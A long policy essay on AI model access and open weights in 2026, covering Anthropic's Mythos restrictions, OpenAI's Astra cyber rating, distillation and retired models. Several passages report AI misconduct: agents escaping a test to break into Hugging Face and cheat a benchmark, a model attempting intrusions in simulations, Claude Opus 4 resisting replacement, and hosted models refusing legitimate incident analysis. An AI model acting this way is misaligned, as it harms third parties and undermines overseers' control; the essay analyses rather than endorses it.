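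OpenAI made a version of this objection in its cybersecurity action plan, where it argued against unrestricted release but also against confining the most advanced hacking abilities to a small number of chosen organisations. As a competitor, OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic's approach look exclusive, but that interest does not affect whether the objection is valid.

Anthropic's best reply is that many of the partners added in June maintained software that many others rely on. When Linux or a web browser gets a fix, hospitals that use it benefit without using Mythos themselves. Anthropic also said it chose partners by how many people a major attack on each could affect, which it estimated at more than 100 million for most of them. If only a few organisations can have the model at first, this is a sensible way to pick them.

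The reply works less well for software that an organisation wrote for itself, or for old systems that nobody updates. It also leaves Anthropic to decide whom to verify. The company seemed to recognise this in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind, but in December it was still making those decisions itself.

Publishing the weights would end Anthropic's control over who can use the model. Anyone with enough hardware could then use it to defend themselves or to attack others. In his August essay, Zuckerberg treated this as the safer outcome because people would use the AI to repair their systems. The backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that he was wrong about software in the short run, even if he was right that broad access is safer eventually. A delay of some months is useful while people are still installing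 fixes, but much less so once they have finished or attackers have an equally good model.

### Astra

OpenAI soon faced a similar problem. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

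A model is Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model this rating. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. A year earlier, the altered version of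 gpt-oss had scored zero on every simulated network when it worked without help.

OpenAI set two conditions for releasing Astra. Its safeguards had to stop malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and they had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. The second condition reflects an incident earlier that summer, when OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while taking a hacking test. When OpenAI simulated that situation without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

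OpenAI judged that it had met both conditions and planned to release the model widely. At first, only a small group of testers would get its advanced hacking abilities. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, which could include work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI thus arrived at nearly the same arrangement as Anthropic, with a guarded version for everyone and a less restricted one for a selected few, although OpenAI's action plan had argued against keeping such abilities within a small group.

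OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking and was obliged to act when Astra crossed it. In its April announcement, Anthropic cited Claude Mythos's abilities but no threshold in its policy. That makes Anthropic's decision harder to predict, but not worse. An outsider could have read OpenAI's framework in advance and known roughly what measures a model like Astra would trigger.

Publishing Astra's weights would defeat both of OpenAI's conditions. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. It still did not refuse about one in twelve, and OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to catch some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. Someone with the weights could run the model without the filters or monitoring, and could also remove the refusals.

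OpenAI also uses a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it in the middle of a task. This gives developers an argument for withholding weights that does not depend on malicious users. A well-meaning person running a downloaded copy might leave out the monitor, and then nothing would check the model for unauthorized actions. OpenAI did not make this argument itself, and Astra's clean record in the simulated tests weakens it somewhat, though the tests covered only a few situations.

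### What restraint cost Anthropic

Anthropic gave up some sales by not offering Mythos Preview to the public in April. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to Glasswing and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The free use cost Anthropic less than its face value because the company set the price.

The restriction also had commercial benefits. After the free credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The partners included a large bank and the three cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models. Anthropic was, in effect, introducing its most expensive product to some of the customers best able to afford it, with heavy publicity about how powerful it was.

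The price suggests another possible motive. By November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40, about two thirds less than the April price. If the high price in April reflected the cost of running the model, Anthropic might have struggled to serve the whole public anyway, and it would have given up less by restricting access than it seemed. This is only an inference from prices, and companies charge high prices for other reasons. It also doesn't explain the pause in November, when the price was much lower.

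Competition with other AI developers is a poor explanation for the limits on access to Mythos Preview, because Google and Microsoft, which build rival models, were among the first to get it. But they received only hosted access, which let Anthropic see what they did with the model and cut them off if it chose. If Anthropic had published the weights, both companies could have studied and altered them. Competition may still help to explain why Anthropic withholds the weights.

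Amodei argued in November that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also wrote that restraint can help the company recruit. Many employees join because of some responsible practice, he said, and Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. In 2016, Sutskever had privately valued openness partly because it, too, attracted researchers to OpenAI.

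Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delays, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One day's trading proves little, since investors may have been reacting to something else or thought that a slower release would prevent an expensive accident. Still, the rise makes the delays weaker evidence of self-sacrifice. They are better evidence that Anthropic believed its own warnings, because a company that expected no danger would have had little reason to risk falling behind.

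An episode in June fits the safety explanation less well. Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help with building rival models, and made those limits visible to users only afterwards, as WIRED reported. The limits could have a safety purpose, because Anthropic's policy treats AI that speeds up AI research as dangerous and the company might not want to give that ability to developers it considers careless. But they also protected Anthropic's lead, and a safety rule works just as well when customers know about it. Hiding the limits made it harder for customers to tell whether Fable could not do a task or Anthropic did not want it done.

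In November Anthropic announced that, as an experiment, it would wait two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones. This restriction is easier to defend, because a company worried about AI research moving too fast ought to slow its own research as well as its rivals', and the wait was at least a small step towards that.

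## The dispute over open weights in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot said K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat both in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

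Observers disagreed about how far K3 was behind the frontier. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, put the gap at three to five months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months, because the model seemed better at benchmarks than at practical work and Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort. Both thought open models had narrowed the gap.

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several ways to do this in 2025, including putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who opposed new regulation had stopped these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left. The day before the report,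 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

Twenty-five companies and organisations answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open models. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, as did SpaceX, whose AI division, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's updated copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

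Anthropic did not sign, and late on Monday 27 July it published a post by Dario Amodei explaining its position. The next day, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) described K3 as free to download, so Moonshot seems to have published the weights on time.

### What OpenAI and Google signed

The closed developers who signed the letter committed themselves to very little. The signatories opposed "premature restrictions on open models" and asked for public investment in computing power and shared tools, but none promised to publish anything. They recommended using frontier models for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised models for everything else. This division suits Google, which sells Gemini and gives away Gemma. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Demis Hassabis pointed to Gemma when they endorsed the letter, according to a report on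 Webull. Hassabis could sign without giving up his view that the best open models should be about a year behind the frontier.

OpenAI's signature is consistent with its 2024 statement to the US government that open weights and hosted access were both useful. Its other statements that July were more guarded. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. OpenAI did not explain how open models would fit into this framework. On 23 July, when reporters asked Greg Brockman about a ban, he said that "having more models is a good thing", but Forlini noted that he did not directly say he opposed one.

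Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a widely shared response to K3. According to Interconnects, his argument is that good free models reduce what closed laboratories can charge, which leaves them less profit to spend on their next models. Investors also value these laboratories less, so they find it harder to raise the rest of the money, and progress at the frontier slows. Lambert thinks Ball is right about this, but welcomes the effect because it gives society more time. He describes Ball as personally supportive of open models, and attributes much of the angry response to another line in the post, which compared the end result of open models to communism without explaining why. Ball was predicting how open weights would affect investment, not asking the government to ban them.

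He presents revenue from closed models as a public benefit. If sales of these models pay for progress, people who want progress should want closed models. OpenAI made a milder version of this argument in 2020, when it said that selling access to GPT-3 would pay for its research.

But many people at these companies weren't sure they wanted faster progress. On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If slower progress is good, Ball's argument supports open weights, although nobody could steer a slowdown caused by falling revenue.

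### The letter and the post

Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter. The table sets out where the two differ.

| Question | The letter | Amodei's post |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer take back published weights? | No, and altered copies are hard to trace | No, and their use is hard to monitor |
| Do open models help defenders more than attackers? | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | The opposite is at least as likely |
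| Does openness improve safeguards? | Yes, because many people can study and fix the models | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Does openness strengthen competition? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| Is it dangerous to leave advanced AI to a few companies? | Yes | No direct answer |
| What should the government do? | Avoid early restrictions and invest in open models | Restrict chip sales to China, act against distillation and require safety tests |

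The signatories called the irreversibility of releasing weights a real risk, but thought that prohibiting open weights was the wrong response. Amodei also opposed a ban, but wanted developers to test capable models before releasing weights they could not take back.

In arguing about defenders and attackers, the two sides were partly discussing different threats. The signatories wrote about hacking. Amodei replied that he feared a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed and distributed Covid vaccines.

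Biology is a good example because a defender with the same model as the attacker still has to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. But it doesn't address the letter's point about hacking. Amodei could have answered that better by citing Project Glasswing, where the model found flaws faster than people could fix them.

Lambert, who has built open models, takes a position between the two. He wrote in Interconnects that publishing the weights of Claude Mythos in July would have done relatively little harm. But he thought it much safer for the best models to stay closed for several months before open models caught up, and he expected the risk to grow.

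On safeguards, Amodei objected to the claim that open models "necessarily" make them easier to develop. The signatories had written more cautiously that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. Techdirt (2026) supported the signatories by citing the history of open-source software, where publishing the code has often led to faster repairs.

The comparison with Linux works for research but much less well for repairs. Outsiders who have the weights can find out why a safeguard fails and design a better one. When programmers fix a flaw in Linux, users install the fix because it protects them. But if researchers find a better way to stop a model from helping with weapons, someone who wants that help will keep using the old copy. A safeguard for an open model therefore has to be in the weights from the start and survive fine-tuning. Amodei did not rule out such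 a safeguard, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer.

He conceded nearly all of his critics' points about competition. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his without stopping bad actors.

In his post, Amodei does not answer the letter's argument that a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. He wrote at length about concentrated power, but his fear was of authoritarian governments. Because he wanted closed models to take his proposed tests too, the tests would address the part of the complaint about failures outsiders cannot detect, but they would not change how many companies control the best models.

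### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights had a new example that month. By the usual account, Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to defend itself against an AI-driven attack after American closed models refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the day K3 launched, mostly supports this account.

The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers, then stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack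 commands. Staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

"Defended itself" is a slight exaggeration, since GLM-5.2 was used to reconstruct the attack, which other systems had detected. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. The advice is sensible, though it also suits Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

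OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nobody had downloaded dangerous weights. Withholding weights is meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model, but it gave no protection when the developer lost control of its own models.

Hugging Face had two problems with hosted models, and only one of them takes open weights to solve. A provider can stop its safeguards from blocking security staff by checking who they are, as Anthropic began to do more widely in October. But Hugging Face also did not want the stolen credentials in the log to leave its own systems, and it could only ensure that by running a model itself.

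GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier but was good enough for this task. The incident is therefore good evidence for having capable open models, but much weaker evidence for publishing the most capable ones. It also can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

### Distillation

The White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The student's developer writes many prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It may throw out bad answers, such as code that does not run. It then trains the student to predict the rest, much as it would with any other text.

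This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 in November, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000. A hundred times as many would cost $8 million, whereas training a leading model costs hundreds of millions.

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, and the letter's signatories defended the technique. The government objected to distillation done secretly and on a large scale. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reported such accusations in April. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic had told a Senate committee in June that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out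 the largest distillation attack it had faced so far.

It is unclear how much distillation from Fable contributed to K3. Interconnects judged that distillation from American models had contributed relatively little, if anything. Mowshowitz thought it had clearly contributed but was far from the whole explanation. Techdirt doubted there had been enough time for it. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, only five weeks before K3, and was unavailable for part of that period.

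Distillation weakens the claim that a developer can contain a capability by withholding weights. If a rival can pay for access to a model, reproduce much of its ability, and then publish the new model's weights, the public gets a similar open model without the first developer's safeguards. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. On that estimate, withholding weights delays the spread of a capability by months. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the conduct American officials complained about involved fraudulent access to APIs and smuggled chips, not open weights. To contain a capability, a developer would also have to restrict the hosted service, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

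In distillation, a student model learns only from the teacher model's outputs, so if a hosted model refuses to write cyberattacks, the student has no attacks to learn from. This might help explain why British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models. Mowshowitz repeats this explanation cautiously, because hacking and ordinary programming are largely the same skill.

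K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on a test of judgment in computational biology. Fable had refused most of that test's questions, so K3 probably did not learn this ability from Fable's answers. If so, Fable's refusals could not have kept K3 from acquiring it.

Techdirt suspected that Amodei's call for action against distillation had nothing to do with safety. It argued that if every capable model had to pass a safety test, the test would catch dangerous abilities however the model had acquired them, and a crackdown would only hurt cheaper competitors. Techdirt's argument leaves out the danger Amodei put first, that an authoritarian state could build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. Such a state would be unlikely to submit a secret military model to a test, so slowing its developers is a goal separate from safety testing. But the crackdown would also protect Anthropic's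 sales, and the company had more to gain from it than most.

### What the post did not explain

Amodei's post shows one of the signs of a justification shaped to answer critics. It opens with the talk of a ban and the letter, and mentions people who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. But its concerns were older. Anthropic had written about misuse and weight theft in 2023, and Amodei cited an essay from six months earlier that described the same two dangers as the post, authoritarian power and misuse. The call for testing also predated the post. A few weeks earlier, according to Axios, Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. The bill would have applied to Anthropic too, and OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

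A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. This raises doubts about Amodei's statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban", but it doesn't show that he was wrong, because the source was anonymous and did not say which laboratories were involved.

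The larger gap is that he defended a view about what the government should do without explaining Anthropic's own practice. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but Anthropic has never published the weights of any Claude model, not even those it placed below its own danger thresholds.

Others offered a commercial explanation. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Axios observed that if open models won, AI would become more of a commodity and profit margins at Anthropic and OpenAI could shrink as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

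Commercial interests may also explain the other side's position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Forlini noted that Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, could pay less for them if open models improved. Most companies' positions in the dispute were predictable from how they earn money. OpenAI and Google were exceptions, but signing did not require them to give up anything they sold.

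### Anthropic's argument in June

Six weeks before the letter, Anthropic had objected to a US government restriction on access to its own models. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no practical way to separate its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

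Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, this method had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic replied that this level of capability was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5, and that defenders used it every day. This was a marginal-risk argument that recalling Fable would prevent little harm because people could get the same help elsewhere.

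In June, about a hundred cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse its order, arguing that restricting a capable model takes it away from people who follow the rules, while everyone else can find another one. The Next Web pointed out that the letter's signatories were making nearly the same case for open weights.

However, Anthropic's argument does not apply to publishing Fable's weights. GPT-5.5 was a fair comparison for Fable as a hosted model because it was also hosted, with its own safeguards and monitoring. Published weights should be compared with what people can already download. In June the best such model was probably GLM-5.2, which was months behind. Anthropic's argument also covered only the small part of Fable's ability that the trick had exposed, whereas publishing the weights would expose all of it, including what the company reserved for approved users of Mythos.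 Finally, Anthropic defended Fable partly by saying that it could detect attacks and shut them down, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help with this, but it could do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

The argument does apply to a weaker Claude model once a comparable open model exists. By the reasoning Anthropic used in June, withholding the Claude model's weights would prevent little harm. Amodei did not draw this conclusion in July.

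The Next Web complained that Anthropic had not publicly explained how selling access differs from publishing weights. A few hours later, Amodei partly explained the difference in a post that discussed monitoring and irreversibility. Anthropic's July call for testing was consistent with its position in June, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

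The June order also illustrates the concentration problem that his post left unanswered. Every customer lost access to Anthropic's two best models because of a single government letter, whereas a company running downloaded weights could have kept working. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models.

### Would mandatory testing amount to a ban?

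Amodei wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, quoted this and other demands and argued that Anthropic was in effect advocating a ban on open weights. Techdirt stopped slightly short of that, saying that Amodei opposed a ban but wanted to ban the conditions that make good open models possible. It accepted that there are legitimate reasons for testing, but warned that compulsory tests can become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford.

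This objection has a stronger version than the one about cost. Once models are capable enough to exceed a danger limit without safeguards, a rule that treats open and hosted models alike on paper would stop mainly the open ones. In a proper test, an open model has to pass without its safeguards, as gpt-oss did, while a hosted model can rely on them to pass. Suppose the limit is 80 on some scale of danger, and an open and a hosted model both score 90 without safeguards. If safeguards bring the hosted model down to 60, its developer may release it, while the open model fails.

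Compulsory testing would also be hard to enforce on Chinese developers. Mowshowitz noted that Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary review. If it also ignored a compulsory test, the US could do little except ban American companies from using the model, which Amodei had called protectionist and useless against bad actors. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate at least on biological weapons.

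The best reply to Iaso is that such a rule would block a model for being dangerous, and most open models aren't dangerous enough to be affected. Amodei supported proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. If an open model fails a test that an equally capable hosted model passes, the result reflects a real difference, because people can strip the safeguards from the open model but not from the hosted one.

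Cost is also a smaller problem if public bodies do the testing. British and American testers published their results on K3's hacking skills on 23 July, a week after its launch and before the weights were due. They found K3 well below the frontier, which also favoured the open model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argued for gathering such evidence about Chinese models instead of banning them or ignoring the risks. Mowshowitz was concerned, however, that nobody was running standard biology tests on open models, and biology was the area that most worried Amodei.

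How close the rule would come to a ban depends mostly on where the limit is set, and Amodei did not propose one in his post. Anthropic and Meta had both tightened their protections because they could not rule out that a model would help someone make a weapon. A legal limit that cautious might well have covered open models already public in April, since one of them did about as well as Muse Spark on Meta's weapons tasks. A limit as high as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking would probably have covered no open model in July.

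Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the White House had settled on a voluntary framework rather than a ban or compulsory tests. Companies could submit closed models for review before release, and open models would not be restricted after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The White House had still not decided what to do about Chinese open models.

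## Older models: do weights stay closed once the risk has passed?

Anthropic's argument for restoring Fable, that people could get the same help elsewhere, is stronger for models that developers no longer sell. Once anyone can download a better model, publishing an old model's weights should add almost no risk, and a developer that withheld them only because it feared misuse could release them.

Open models have usually caught up by the time a developer retires a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, about 13 months after releasing it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, after 14 months. The best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier that year.

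An open model can score much higher than an older closed one. Google reported that the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed model it has since retired, scored 46.2% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Gemma 4 31B, which Google published 23 months later, scored 84.3%. GPQA Diamond doesn't test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, but AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in a long hacking exercise. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 about seven months before Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5, in January 2027.

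### xAI's promises

Elon Musk's xAI has come closer than any other closed developer to a policy of publishing old models. In March 2024, soon after suing OpenAI, Musk announced that xAI would open-source Grok. It did so six days later, as It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) recounts. xAI published the weights of Grok-1's base model, the version before fine-tuning for conversation, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

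Musk later said xAI planned to open each model once the next was complete. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*, written when Grok 3 came out in February 2025, described this as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI. The plan has the same weakness as Google's one-year lag, because the release depends on when the next model is ready and not on what the old one can do.

In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year. He said Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks earlier. The *South China Morning Post* presented xAI's release as part of a race against Chinese open models (Jiang, *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*).

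This time xAI published the finished Grok 2 model but not the base model or the training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*. The download is about 500 gigabytes, and running the model requires eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, shows 7,813 downloads in one month and no company offering to host the model. If few people wanted it, xAI probably gave up little by publishing it.

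The licence is much stricter than Grok-1's. Under the version xAI (2025) updated in November, anyone may use the weights for research, and businesses may use them if they follow xAI's acceptable use rules. Nobody may use the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models, although a later clause says the agreement puts no restrictions on outputs. xAI can also revoke the licence, which would make further use unlawful but would not remove the copies people already have. An AI engineer quoted by Deccan Chronicle called some of the terms "anti-competitive".

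Grok 3's weights were due around February 2026. Early that month, someone asked Musk on X whether xAI would open the model, and he answered "Yes" (TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, 2026). At the OpenAI trial that spring, he testified that xAI would open its advanced models but had not yet done so. In July, It's FOSS found no sign of Grok 3's weights, and xAI had apparently still not published them by December 2026.

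Concern about misuse probably doesn't explain the delay. Grok 3 was a year old when the deadline passed, and Musk had confirmed the plan that same month without mentioning any danger. SpaceX had bought xAI less than a week before Musk's "Yes", in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, and 37 state attorneys general had begun coordinated legal action against xAI over content moderation, as TechBriefly reports. The new owner or the legal action might well have slowed a release, but Musk does not seem to have given either as a reason. He may have had no strong incentive to keep the promise on time.

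### Retired GPT models

OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 2020 it justified keeping GPT-3 behind an API by citing revenue, the model's size and the risk of misuse. These reasons no longer fit GPT-3 well. OpenAI has stopped selling it, companies host open models many times its size, and anyone planning misuse can download a better model.

The October 2022 email that Willison published suggests that misuse had stopped being the main obstacle much earlier. Altman wanted to give away a new model about as capable as GPT-3. GPT-3 itself was far too big for consumer hardware, so he had a practical reason to build a new one. But if he was willing to give away that level of ability, something other than misuse probably explains why OpenAI did not also publish GPT-3. One possible reason is the exclusive licence it had sold to Microsoft. Publishing the weights would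 have ended the exclusivity Microsoft had paid for, and the contract may have forbidden it.

Some users want the old models back. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asks the company to publish GPT-4o, which had disappeared that February, and calls it "the first human and emotional model". The same user also asks for GPT-4o mini, hoping to run it at home. Others want a successor to gpt-oss. OpenAI does not reply in the thread, and a few enthusiasts are not good evidence of wider demand. Researchers want old weights so they can repeat earlier experiments.

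GPT-4o is a harder case than GPT-3 because the marginal risk argument depends on one model being able to substitute for another. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will take whichever model works best, but someone emotionally attached to GPT-4o won't accept a better open model in its place. If the attachment is unhealthy, publishing the weights could add harm no matter how many stronger models are already available. This worry has some basis, since OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much. It would be a respectable reason for withholding the model, but it concerns harm to willing users, while OpenAI's published reasons for withholding weights have mostly concerned people who want to hurt others.

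### Retired Claude models

Anthropic retired its first Claude models in November 2024 and has since retired more than a dozen others, but it has not published the weights of any of them. Some of these decisions are easy to defend. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections, so it has good reason to be slow about publishing that model's weights.

Keeping Claude Sonnet 3.7's weights private is harder to explain. Anthropic had judged that the model did not need those protections, and stopped selling it through its own API in February 2026, when it was a year old. Neither severe misuse nor lost sales of the model itself seems a strong reason to withhold the weights. Anthropic lets Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so sales may not have ended everywhere at once, but that could only justify delaying a release.

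In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models with significant internal use from that date on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment does not include publishing them. Anthropic also said that before retiring a model, it will interview the model about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

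Anthropic gave four reasons to worry about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers lose the chance to study retired models. The models might also have interests of their own, which Anthropic called the most speculative concern. The fourth reason is safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when it had no ethical way to prevent this, its aversion to shutdown led to what Anthropic called concerning behaviour. A model that expects the company to keep its weights may have less reason to resist.

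Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitment for going beyond anything at other laboratories, but wrote that much remained to be done to keep old models accessible. Preservation alone does not help an outside researcher who wants to study Claude 2. Anthropic says the promise avoids "irreversibly closing any doors", but publishing the weights would also be irreversible. Preserving them privately leaves the choice of whether to publish open indefinitely, and also gives Anthropic a growing archive to guard against theft.

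Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It seems to mean hosted access, because it ties the idea to reducing the cost of serving them. It says this cost rises roughly with the number of models it offers, so it has to retire old ones to make room. This is a good reason to stop hosting a model, but if anything it favours publishing the weights, since other people would then pay for the computers. Publication would also help the users and researchers Anthropic is worried about.

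Releasing an older model's weights might not help the model. Someone who thinks Claude could have interests may not want strangers to have copies they can retrain or mistreat as they like. Anthropic did not make this argument in its commitment, but it is one of the few reasons for withholding weights that would apply equally to the oldest and weakest Claude.

### Reasons that do not depend on misuse

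None of these developers seems to have explained publicly why it withholds the weights of models it has retired. Their other statements support some possible reasons better than others.

| Possible reason | Nearest public statement |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets | OpenAI cited competition when it hid GPT-4's design in 2023 |
| Personal or copyrighted text in the weights | xAI's licence mentions copyrights "embodied" in its materials |
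| Help in attacking current models | None found, so this is an inference |
| Legal exposure | xAI's licence disclaims most liability, but xAI did publish |
| Cost of preparing a release | Anthropic cites the cost of hosting old models, not of publishing them |

**Trade secrets** are the best-documented reason for keeping older weights closed. People need to know a model's architecture to run it, so publishing GPT-4's weights would reveal the size and design that OpenAI declined to disclose. That information was valuable in 2023 but is probably worth much less now that developers of stronger open models have published their designs. It stays valuable longer if newer products still use the same design, which outsiders usually can't tell. OpenAI seems to have avoided the problem with gpt-oss by building it from publicly known components, but it can't do that for a model it has already trained.

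**Memorised text** is a problem because language models can reproduce some of their training data, including personal details and passages from books. On a hosted service, the developer can block such answers and limit how many times a user tries. Someone with the weights can try millions of prompts. They can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each word of a particular passage. If the model predicts an obscure text almost perfectly, that text was probably in its training data. This evidence would be useful to an author suing over training data, and the method works as well on a retired model as on a new one.

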